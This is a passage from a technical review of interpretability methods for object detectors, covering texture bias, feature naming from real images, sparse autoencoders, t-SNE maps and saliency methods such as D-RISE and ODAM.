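For large objects, the control supports Cao and Johnson. When the program repainted only the objects, processing alone removed 13 points and the new texture removed another 31. For small objects, processing the whole image without adding any style removed 81 points, leaving only 19. The new texture removed 15 of those 19, a larger proportion than for large objects, so we can't tell from these figures whether small objects depend less on texture. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the difference between shape and texture may disappear in objects of so few pixels.

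In the background rows, small objects lost as much at zero strength as at full strength. Theodoridis and colleagues read these rows as support for the idea that small objects depend on context. But a person can still easily recognize the background at zero strength, so if the models needed a recognizable road around a small car, a full repaint should have done more harm. The loss may instead come from damage to fine detail around the object, which affects the features at its edge.

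DETR was the least robust model type overall, although its designers added segmentation only as an extension. Rathjens and colleagues found that recolouring objects did not lower DETR's accuracy. Style transfer changes both colour and texture, so the two results suggest that the unfamiliar texture caused most of the drop in accuracy. Theodoridis and colleagues also found that a model's architecture affected its robustness, but its pretraining data and method hardly did.

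### The dispute over texture

The style-transfer test comes from research on classifiers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) concludes that recognition networks rely too much on texture and too little on overall shape. The usual experiment gives a network an image with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and records which class it predicts. ResNet-50 predicts the texture class in 70% to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

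Recent work has weakened this evidence. The same paper reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raises an ordinary network's shape score about as much as training on repainted images does. The score can therefore rise without a change in how the network represents shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) finds that the texture in such images also contains traces of the original object's shape, and that people often disagree about which texture they see. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original conclusion outright, using tests that suppress one cue at a time. *The Shape of Events* (2026) makes the more limited point that a network that prefers shape when the two cues conflict need not depend on shape when they agree.

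Cao and Johnson's test avoids some of these problems. Their repainted objects have the texture of a painting rather than of another class, so nothing competes with the correct label, and the background stays the same. The test measures how much confidence a detector loses without the usual texture, which is closer to measuring reliance on texture than preference for it. Repainting still disturbs edges inside the object, so some of the lost confidence may come from damaged shape.

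There is less evidence on texture than on context for current detectors. The models that Theodoridis and colleagues compared date from 2021 or earlier and include none of the newer designs from the background experiment. But Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five current detectors by rotating a single object in its original photograph and filling the gap behind it. On average, the detectors missed 94% more of the rotated objects. A detector that relied on texture alone should have been affected much less, although some textures, such as a zebra's stripes, also have a direction. Current detectors therefore seem to depend also on how an object's parts are arranged and on the object being the usual way up.

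## Naming detector features with real images

It is always unclear how much of a synthesized picture came from the search or the image prior. Researchers can avoid this problem by using real photographs. They run a large collection through the detector, find the regions where one unit is most active, and look for what those regions share. The name they give the feature is still uncertain, because a person has to identify the common element from a handful of examples.

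### Sixteen regions out of ten million

Girshick and colleagues visualized R-CNN's features by treating a single unit as if it were an object detector. They computed the unit's activation on about 10 million region proposals held out from training, sorted the proposals by activation, removed near-duplicates with non-maximum suppression, and displayed the top 16. They did not average the regions, because an average would hide that a unit can respond to several different things.

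The units came from the last convolutional layer after max pooling, which has 256 channels on a grid of 6 by 6 positions. All 36 units in a channel apply the same filter at different positions, so the 9,216 units have only 256 different functions. A unit near the centre depends on a square 195 pixels wide in a 227-pixel-wide input. This makes naming harder, because the square usually contains most of an object and the unit may be responding to any part of it.

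Some units were easy to name, such as one for people and one for text. One responded to red blobs, another to shiny reflections, and a third to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the network combines a few features tuned to particular classes with many others for shape, texture, colour and material.

The network had already been trained for detection, but its earlier training as a classifier probably shaped these units more. Detection training raised average precision from 44.2% to 47.3% when R-CNN classified regions using this layer's features, and from 44.7% to 54.2% when it used features from the last layer before the output. Girshick and colleagues infer that the convolutional features were already general and that most of the gain came from the layers above.

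The display also shows very little of what a unit responds to. Sixteen regions are the top 0.00016% of 10 million, and later layers also receive the unit's weaker activations. A unit whose strongest responses are all to dog faces might respond half as strongly to many other things.

### A third of the parts, after a good deal of help

Pictures like these had led Zeiler and Fergus, and Simonyan and colleagues, to suggest that networks learn object parts such as wheels and legs. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, counted how often this happens. They tested their main network, the detection-trained AlexNet from R-CNN, on 105 parts from 16 object classes in PASCAL-Part, a dataset of photographs in which annotators have outlined object parts.

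They turned each filter into a part detector. Every local peak in the filter's activation map counted as one detection, scored by its activation. Because a peak only indicates a large square of the image, they trained a regressor for each pair of filter and part to predict the part's box from the peak's position and the nine activations around it. A detection was correct if its IoU with a real instance of the part was at least 0.4, and AP measured how well the filter detected the part.

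In the last convolutional layer, the best single filter for each part had an AP of 19.0% on average, or 6.1% without the regression step. Combinations of filters chosen by a genetic algorithm, which starts from random combinations and repeatedly recombines the most successful ones, reached 24.2%. Using all 256 filters at once gave only 9.2%, because the irrelevant ones added false alarms.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerged if the best combination of filters reached an AP of 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts did. Horse torsos reached 72.3% and cat heads 59.1%, but human feet only 2.6%. For 71 parts, a combination found more than half of the instances. Many filters therefore respond to a part, but also to many other things.

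The count of 34 is probably too high, because the researchers looked only inside the boxes of objects that have the part, ignored the background, and used photographs from the detector's own training set. But the test may also miss filters for some small parts, because an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small part much more than that of a large one. Larger parts did score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and AP. However, bicycle wheels and human heads scored about 60% while covering only about a fifth of the object, so size can't be the whole explanation.

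The researchers also measured what share of filters respond to any part. For each filter and object class, an annotator saw the ten images of that class with the strongest activations and judged whether the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven. Two expert annotators split the 4,096 questions and agreed 79% of the time on a class that both judged.

For the average class, 7% of the filters, or about 18, responded to a part. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. The annotators found no common element for 78% of the filters.

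The 7% figure applies to one object class at a time. A filter for bicycle wheels need not match any part of a cat, so the share of filters that match a part of at least one class could be much higher. But a filter that matches a part in one class may respond to different parts in others. From pictures of cars alone, one filter would have seemed to be a wheel filter, but it also responded to legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

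Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that 59 of the 105 annotated parts emerged when they looked only at the top ten images, compared with 34 under the AP test. They attribute the difference mainly to the top-ten test being easier, since a filter has to be consistent only on its strongest activations. They suggest that earlier claims about parts came from looking at too few images.

### What detection training adds

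Three of the six networks in the study had trained for detection. The table gives the average AP over the 105 parts for the best combinations of filters in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Training | Average AP for parts |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet classification, then PASCAL detection | 24.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet classification | 23.2% |
| AlexNet | PASCAL detection only | 18.2% |
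| AlexNet | classification of scenes | 18.1% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification, then PASCAL detection | 26.1% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification | 22.1% |

Detection training after ImageNet added 1 point for AlexNet and 4 for VGG-16, a deeper network. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the detection networks had trained on the test photographs and the ImageNet classifiers had not. The low score for detection training alone probably reflects PASCAL's small size. Most part filters in these detectors therefore probably came from classification training.

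### Nine filters for each class

A filter can respond to wheels without affecting the detector's output. To find the filters that matter, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one filter's activations to zero and measured how far the class score fell. With $s_i$ for the normal score on image $i$ and $s_i^{j}$ for the score without filter $j$, the filter's importance for a class is

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( s_i - s_i^{j} \right),$$

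averaged over the $n$ images of that class. They called a filter discriminative if $\delta_j$ was more than twice the standard deviation over all 256 filters.

On average, only 9 filters were discriminative for a class. Removing all of them lowered the class score, normally 69.2, by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. Of the discriminative filters, 40% responded to a part, compared with 7% of all filters. The annotators found no common element in 18% of the discriminative filters, compared with 78% of all filters. Looking at top-activating regions is therefore much more informative if one first selects the filters that affect the score.

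Blacking out parts of the image gave similar results. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, windows for buses and the head for cats. Parts that mattered more for the score also tended to be the ones that had emerged, with a correlation of 0.65. A part's importance correlated even more strongly with its size, at 0.87, as expected, since blacking out a large part such as a horse's torso removes most of the object. These tests also measured only class scores on cropped objects, so they don't show which filters help to place the box.

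### Are parts stored in groups of filters?

The genetic algorithm's success suggests that a single filter is often the wrong unit to name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had already argued in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* that populations of filters encode object parts. Their network was VGG-16, trained to classify ImageNet images, not to detect objects.

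They ran the network on photographs of one class, such as cars, and recorded the vector of all filter activations at each sampled grid position. They then grouped similar vectors with k-means clustering, called each cluster a visual concept, and displayed the image patches whose vectors lay closest to its centre. They roughly estimated that the patches looked alike for about 70% of the clusters, compared with about 30% of the single filters.

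They also used distance from a cluster's centre as a detection score and compared the best cluster for each part with the best single filter. The average AP for 35 car parts was 0.53 with clusters and 0.36 with single filters. For bicycles, the figures were 0.83 and 0.75. The best filter did better on some parts, including two of the nine bus parts, where it reached 0.38 and 0.31 compared with 0.32 and 0.27 for the best cluster.

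The comparison favours the clusters in one respect, because the algorithm fitted them only to photographs of cars, while the network learned its filters for 1,000 classes. But even 64 clusters located key points on cars slightly better than the best of the 512 filters (0.40 against 0.38). The clusters worked well only after the researchers scaled every activation vector to the same length, which suggests that the relative strengths of the filters' activations matter more for identifying a part than their overall strength.

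Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' results partly agree. Their best combinations used an average of about 19 filters per part, but for human heads the algorithm could not improve on a single filter, which reached 58.2%. In a network trained for detection, some parts have their own filter, but most seem to need several. Many of Wang and colleagues' clusters responded to two or three parts that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows, rather than just one.

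### Tracing a detection through one channel

Activation also doesn't show whether the detector used a feature for a particular detection. In a photograph of a rider on a horse, channels for people will be active even if we are asking why the detector reported the horse. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat et al., 2022) introduced L-CRP, which ranks channels by their contribution to one chosen detection. L-CRP treats each channel as one concept, so channels that respond to several concepts remain a problem.

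The method begins with the class score of one box, which it calls the relevance of that output. It then passes the relevance back through the network layer by layer. A neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Each neuron then adds up what it receives from all the neurons above it. Several variants of the rule treat negative contributions differently, since these can make the shares very large and noisy.

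To isolate one channel, the program stops at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every other channel to zero, and passes the remaining relevance down to the pixels. The resulting heat map shows which parts of the image contributed to this detection through that channel. To help people name the channel, the program also collects the photographs in which the channel's relevance, rather than its activation, was highest, and crops them to the relevant region.

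Dreyer and colleagues then measure how much of a channel's evidence comes from outside the object. For channel $i$ and $n$ detections of one class, the context score is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{positive relevance outside the object's box in detection } k}{\text{all positive relevance in detection } k}.$$

Suppose a channel has the following relevance in three detections of frisbees:

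| Detection | Inside the box | Outside the box | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |

The context score is the average of the three shares, or 0.55. The share of the total relevance is 12/24, or 0.50. The two differ because the average counts every detection equally, however much relevance it contains. The score may understate the use of context because boxes include some background in their corners, which it counts as part of the object.

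Channel 28 in a late layer of YOLOv6 shows why relevance works better here than activation. It responds to the spotted pattern of giraffe skin, so in a photograph with several giraffes it is active on all of them. If three giraffes activated it equally, two thirds of its activation would lie outside any one giraffe's box, and a score based on activation would be 0.67, as though the skin pattern were background. L-CRP's heat map is mostly confined to the giraffe whose detection it explains, so a score based on relevance is much lower.

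### Testing the relevance scores

If relevance identifies the channels that a detector uses, removing the most relevant ones first should lower the class score quickly. Dreyer and colleagues removed channels one by one in different orders and measured how steeply the score fell, with higher numbers for a steeper fall. For YOLOv6, the number was 1.45 with the best variant of the relevance rule, 1.09 with plain gradients, and 1.00 with average activation. The three methods ranked in the same order on YOLOv5. Plain gradients did best on one of the two segmentation networks the researchers tested, so relevance's advantage over gradients is less general than its advantage over activation.

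Relevance also concentrates on fewer channels, but the number is still large. With the most concentrated variant, 17.8% of YOLOv6's channels accounted for 80% of the relevance. In a layer of 512 channels, that would be about 91, and someone would have to name each one from its own set of pictures.

To test the context scores, the researchers replaced the background of objects with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. It should change more in channels with high context scores. The correlation between context score and change in relevance was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Scores based on activation had lower correlations, 0.71 and 0.66, and their typical error over all the networks was more than twice as large (0.40 against 0.17).

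This is reasonable support for using relevance. It is weaker support for tracing relevance to the pixels, because the coarse relevance map at the channel's own layer did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.70 for YOLOv6. The test also isn't independent of the method, since it uses relevance to measure the change.

### Dogs help find frisbees

Dreyer and colleagues used the context scores to find that YOLOv6's frisbee detections depended on channels for dogs. When they erased the dog from a photograph and filled the gap, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee. They also set the dog channels to zero without changing the photographs. The frisbee output fell by about 6% when a dog was present and hardly changed when there was none.

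The second half of that result is a weaker control than it looks, because the dog channels are presumably almost inactive in a photograph without a dog, so setting them to zero changes little. A stricter test would be to remove other channels that are just as active in the photographs with dogs. If this lowered the frisbee output less than removing the dog channels does, the effect would be specific to the dog channels.

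YOLOv6 relied on people to detect surfboards more than it relied on surfboards to detect people. In some photographs, removing three of the 512 channels was enough for it to miss the surfboard. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where 97% of the photographs with a surfboard also contain a person, but only 5% of those with a person contain a surfboard. Surfboards also appear in Cao and Johnson's synthesized pictures of people. A surfboard may raise the "person" score during a search, but on real photographs, at least in YOLOv6, the stronger effect is that of people on surfboard detection.

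The same channel can respond to the object in detections of one class and to the background in detections of another. One YOLOv6 channel for wavy texture responded to blankets in detections of beds, to feathers in detections of birds, and to water around boats. Researchers therefore have to compute a channel's context score separately for each class.

### Splitting mixed channels with sparse autoencoders

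A sparse autoencoder tries to replace mixed channels with a longer list of directions, each of which ideally stands for one thing. It is a small network trained on the activation vectors of another network, whose weights stay fixed. Given a vector $e$, it computes a list of coefficients $z$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{enc}(e - b)\right), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\, z + b.$$

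Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, $b$ is a learned offset, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

which asks for an accurate reconstruction with few active coefficients. This is the same idea as the dictionary in HOGgles, except that the entries are directions in feature space and a trained encoder finds the coefficients in a single step.

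Suppose two channels have to represent wheels, faces and text. Wheels produce the activation vector (1, 0), faces (0, 1), and text (0.71, 0.71). Both channels respond to text, so neither can be named after a single concept. An autoencoder with one direction for each of the three can rebuild the text vector as 0.71 of "wheel" plus 0.71 of "face", or as 1 of "text". The coefficients add up to 1.42 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the sparsity penalty is lower for "text" alone.

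This training doesn't refer to human concepts, so people still have to name the directions, usually by looking at the images that activate them most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this works only for directions tied to one place in the image. Because a transformer mixes information between positions, the patch with the strongest activation may not contain what caused it.

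*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways the directions themselves can be flawed. One is splitting, where several directions each cover part of a concept. If 50 photographs contain car wheels and 50 contain bicycle wheels, a direction for car wheels alone finds only half of the photographs with wheels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.67, while the two directions together score 1. The paper therefore matches each annotated concept to a small group of directions.

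Klotz and colleagues then check the match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the directions matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. In their tests on autoencoders for the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. A larger dictionary offers more chances for a coincidental match, which the image pairs help expose. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size and report that the other measures they examined could not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

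*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction's name predicts how strongly images activate it. A captioning model described patches of the images that activated a direction most, and a language model inferred the common concept, then used it to predict the activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect name would score 1. Across 27 combinations of three autoencoder designs, three datasets and three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a Vision Transformer), the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders rebuilt the activations accurately.

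The directions may still be meaningful despite these low scores, because the captions may omit the detail that matters, and Chiaburu and colleagues note that the inferred concepts were often generic. The scores do contain some signal, since shuffling the captions reduced one of them from 0.35 to about zero. In a small survey, people scored 0.51 for a direction named "branches" and 0.63 for one named "water", compared with the language model's 0.66 and 0.88. The scores didn't correlate strongly with any of the usual quality measures, such as sparsity or reconstruction accuracy, so an autoencoder that does well on those may still have directions that nobody can name.

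All this evidence comes from general image encoders, and detectors may differ. One could train an autoencoder on a detector's activations in the same way, and Dreyer and colleagues say that L-CRP extends easily from channels to directions. One could then repeat the frisbee experiment with a "dog" direction and check whether that direction predicts the missed frisbees better than the dog channels do.

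### Maps of region features

"Feature-space visualization" can also mean a scatter plot in which each dot represents the feature vector of one image or region. For R-CNN, one might plot 5,000 regions, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers, in two dimensions, coloured by class. The plot shows how the vectors are arranged but not what any of them contains, so people usually also inspect the photographs the vectors came from.

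The best-known method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). It first converts the distances between feature vectors $x_i$ into neighbour probabilities,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)},$$

and averages the two directions of each pair into $p_{ij}$, scaled so that all pairs sum to 1. It defines similar probabilities $q_{ij}$ for the dots $y_i$ on the map, in proportion to $1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)$. It then moves the dots to minimize

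$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Close neighbours have a large $p_{ij}$, so drawing them far apart incurs a large penalty. Errors in the distances between remote pairs incur a much smaller one. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a newer and usually faster method, links each vector to its nearest neighbours and arranges the dots so that linked ones lie close together. Both methods are designed to preserve neighbourhoods, and they lose much of the other structure.

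A flat map can't avoid distorting some distances. Suppose the average vectors for cars, people, bicycles and dogs are all 10 units from one another. A flat map can't show this, because at most three points in a plane can be equally far apart. If the four sit at the corners of a square with sides of 10, the diagonal pairs are 14.1 apart and look less similar. The random start may affect which classes end up on the diagonals.

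Cluster size is just as unreliable in t-SNE. It chooses $\sigma_i$ for each vector so that all vectors have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. This spreads out dense groups and compresses loose ones. If car regions had nearly identical features and chair regions varied widely, the two clusters could still look about the same size. With a low perplexity, even random data can form clumps.

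Such a map can still help find patches worth checking. If a false alarm's dot lies in the middle of the dots for cars, its features may really resemble those of cars, as Vondrick and colleagues argued for their patch of sea water. One can check by computing the false alarm's nearest neighbours from the full feature vectors and looking at those photographs.

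## How feature visualization differs from a saliency map of one detection

The inverted picture of the sea-water patch contains whatever the HOG features retained, including edges that had no effect on the "car" score, so it can't show which ripples the detector responded to. Saliency maps address that question, either by hiding regions and rerunning the detector or by following gradients back from one of its outputs.

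### Hiding parts of the image at random

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). It needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a commercial detector whose weights are secret.

The user first picks a target, which is a box and a class. The program draws a grid of 16 by 16 cells and switches each cell on or off at random with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, with soft borders between cells, shifts it by a random amount and blacks out the photograph wherever a cell is off. The detector then runs on what remains and returns many candidate boxes. The target box may have moved, shrunk or changed class, so the program compares every candidate with the target and keeps the best match. For mask $M_i$ and candidates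 $j$, the weight of the mask is

$$w_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert \, \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j .$$

Here $L$ is a box, $P$ is its list of class probabilities and $t$ marks the target. $O_j$ is the objectness, the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any class. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, provide no such number, and the program then leaves the factor out. Because the three factors multiply, a candidate has to match the target on all of them. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the masks,

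$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i .$$

Take the car in the street photograph as the target, and divide the picture into the car's front, its rear, the road and the wall. Three masks might give these results:

| Mask | Visible regions | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | front, road | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | rear, road | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | front, wall | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

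The front gets 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26, the road 0.87, the wall 0.54 and the rear 0.15. The wall scores higher than the rear of the car only because it happened to appear together with the front. Using more masks averages out such coincidences. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 for most of their pictures, which took about 70 seconds per photograph with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN.

The background's value would stay above zero even with an unlimited number of masks. Suppose the weight is 1 whenever the front is visible and 0 otherwise. The front is visible in half of the masks, and the wall is visible together with the front in a quarter of them. The wall then gets half the value of the front although it doesn't affect the weight, so only the differences between regions are meaningful in such a map.

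Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on errors they had set up themselves. They trained YOLOv3 on COCO photographs after adding a coloured dot to a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. At test time, a dot on an empty stretch of background could make the detector report a hydrant there, and the map for this false alarm highlighted the dot. This is better evidence for D-RISE than a plausible map of an ordinary photograph, although they show only a few examples and don't report how often the map was right.

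The target can be any box and label, so D-RISE can produce a map even for an object that the detector missed. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector had the right features and failed at a later step, perhaps in NMS. The map alone is weak evidence for this, because some region always has the highest value, even when all the weights are tiny.

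### Following the gradient of one output

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, use the detector's internal features and need no masks. Write $A^k$ for the map of channel $k$ in a chosen layer and $Y$ for one output of one detection, either its class score or a coordinate of its box. The heat map is

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k G\left( \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k} \right) \circ A^k \right).$$

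The program computes the gradient of $Y$ with respect to every value in the layer. It smooths the gradients with a Gaussian blur $G$, whose width depends on the object's size, and multiplies them by the features position by position ($\circ$). It then adds up the channels and uses ReLU to set negative totals to zero, so the map shows only evidence that raised $Y$.

ODAM differs from Grad-CAM, a popular method for classifiers, mainly in multiplying each channel's value by its gradient separately at each position. Grad-CAM first averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid. Suppose a grid has two positions, each with a car, and a channel has the value 4 at both. The gradient of the first car's score is 0.5 at the first position and 0 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and gives both cars a value of 1. ODAM, ignoring the blur, gives 2 to the first car and 0 to the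 second. Because of this averaging, Grad-CAM tends to highlight every person in a crowd even when the map is meant to explain the detection of only one.

Zhao and Chan compared ODAM with D-RISE on FCOS and COCO photographs. Two of their tests check whether a map ranks the pixels correctly. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the detector's remaining confidence, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

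| Measure | ODAM | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| Highest point of the map lies in the object's box | 91.9% | 82.6% |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 73.1% | 17.4% |
| People ranked the map first among four methods | 53.8% | 35.1% |

ODAM was also much faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE took about 3 minutes per photograph. But the two methods nearly tied on deletion, and ODAM's largest lead is on the share of the map's values that fall inside the box, which is a questionable measure. D-RISE gives substantial values to background that had no effect, which probably explains much of its low share. More importantly, if the detector used the surroundings, a correct map should extend beyond the box, and it would score lower for doing so. People's rankings have a similar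 weakness, since a map that closely covers the object looks right whether or not the detector relied on the object alone.

One of Zhao and Chan's experiments shows the conflict. They retrained the detector so that its maps for different objects overlapped less. The share of the map inside the box rose to 79.6%, but the insertion score fell to 46.7 and the deletion score worsened to 74.5. They acknowledge that there is a trade-off, because a map that separates objects perfectly leaves out context.

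ODAM's advantage is clearest in crowds. On CrowdHuman, a dataset whose only class is people, the highest point of D-RISE's map fell inside the correct box in 1.5% of cases, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. Zhao and Chan attribute this to D-RISE's class factor. With only one class, the class similarity is 1 for every candidate, and a box on a neighbouring person can still overlap the target well.

### Newer methods, and maps of errors

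ODAM's lead over D-RISE doesn't hold for every detector. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on Grounding DINO, which detects objects a user names in words. D-RISE did better on insertion (0.441 against 0.310) and deletion (0.040 against 0.052). Chen and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO mixes text and image features so thoroughly that its gradients reflect both.

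Their own method, Visual Precision Search (VPS), replaces the random masks with a search. It cuts the photograph into about 100 patches and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the patch that most increases

$$F(S) = s(S) + 1 - s(V \setminus S).$$

$V$ is the set of all patches, $S$ is the set chosen so far, and $s$ is the best product of IoU and class confidence that the detector reaches on a given set. The search therefore favours patches that are enough to produce the detection and whose removal destroys it. VPS reached 0.546 on insertion, but some of its lead comes from the search objective, because $s$ is very close to what the insertion test measures. The search is also slow, since with 100 patches it evaluates 5,050 sets and runs the detector twice for each. *PhaseWin* (2026) proposes a more efficient search and compares it with the greedy search on misclassified and missed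 objects as well as correct detections.

Chen and colleagues also used VPS to study errors. They gave the search the correct box and label and checked whether Grounding DINO could detect the object correctly with some patches hidden. It could for 69.7% of the COCO objects it had misclassified and 41.3% of those it had missed. With D-RISE's maps, the figures were 50.3% and 26.9%. They conclude that the hidden patches, often background, had interfered with the detection. That is plausible, but the search tries thousands of combinations, guided by the correct answer, so some successes may be due to chance. If the search could make the detector report a wrong label just as often, we could learn little about the original error from the hidden patches.

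DETR and its descendants allow a much cheaper kind of map. Each decoder slot's attention weights already form a map over the image. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, pick the slot that matches the target and combine its weights from all six decoder layers, which requires neither gradients nor masks. They compared the result with earlier methods on five detectors. The table gives insertion scores for class confidence on two of them, and the time per object on DETR:

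| Method | Insertion, DETR | Insertion, Deformable DETR | Seconds, DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.270 | 18.0 |
| ODAM | 0.178 | 0.273 | 0.17 |
| VPS | 0.238 | 0.310 | 63.0 |
| EIVE | 0.229 | 0.387 | 0.04 |

EIVE was the fastest of the four methods and did best or nearly best on insertion. Their deletion scores differed much less. On Deformable DETR, D-RISE, VPS and EIVE all scored between 0.31 and 0.33.

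On average, 92% of EIVE's map for Deformable DETR lay inside the object's box, but the detector missed many more objects when Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the background. A detector can use context even when its map lies mostly inside the box, because the encoder mixes information between positions, and what the decoder collects inside the box may have come from elsewhere in the photograph. Xiang and colleagues also made maps only for confident, correct detections, so the average would exclude any object that a detector misses on an unfamiliar background.

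### What happens when the weights are random

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with what the detector learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem in classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random values and recomputes the map. The other compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. In 2023, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*.

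They used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a version of each that averages over noisy copies of the image. All four methods trace an output back to individual pixels. For the weight test, they randomized three detectors layer by layer, starting from the last layer, and judged how the maps changed for 15 sampled COCO images. All four methods scored the maximum of 7 on EfficientDet-D0, a fairly recent single-stage detector. They all scored 5 on SSD, an older single-stage detector, because its maps traced edges even with random weights. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5, while guided backpropagation, whose maps kept a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random, scored only 1.

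Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the maps for EfficientDet-D0 were the most sensitive to the weights. Their results only partly support their conclusion that it is the only detector whose explanations pass both tests. They report the label test for a single detector, a version of SSD trained on sonar images of marine debris, and none of the methods failed it. They also write at one point that all the methods pass the weight test, because every map changed to some degree. They infer that the choice of detector matters more than the choice of method, but the gap between 1 and 5 on Faster R-CNN shows that the method can matter a good deal too.

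A map that fails this test isn't evidence of what the detector learned. Suppose a map of the false car highlights the crests of the ripples. If it highlights the same crests when the weights are random, it is probably only showing the edges in the photograph, and we can't conclude that the crests caused the false detection. They may still have caused it, since the test discredits only the map.

Passing the weight test doesn't show that a saliency map is correct, because a map that changes completely when the detector's weights change may still highlight the wrong region. Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't test D-RISE or ODAM, but Petsiuk and colleagues ran the weight test on D-RISE and got unintelligible maps from random weights. This is expected, because D-RISE computes its map as a sum of masks, each weighted using only the detector's outputs.

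### The car in the sea water

The detector that reported a car in the water was a DPM, and for this kind of detector we can compare the two approaches exactly. Once a DPM has placed its parts, its score is a weighted sum of HOG values,

$$S = b + \sum_c \sum_k w_{ck}\, \phi_{ck},$$

where $c$ runs over the cells, $k$ over the numbers in each cell, and $b$ collects the terms that do not depend on the features. The gradient of the score with respect to $\phi_{ck}$ is simply $w_{ck}$. ODAM's product, without the blur and the ReLU, is therefore the exact amount that each cell added to the score.

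Suppose two cells of the patch each contain a horizontal edge with a HOG value of 0.2. The car template has a weight of 0.5 for such an edge in the upper cell, where a roof would be, and 0 in the lower one. The saliency map therefore assigns 0.1 to the upper cell and 0 to the lower one, while feature inversion draws both edges equally strongly. A boat template might have these weights reversed. Its saliency map would highlight the lower cell, but the inverted picture would stay the same because inversion uses $\phi$ and not $w$.

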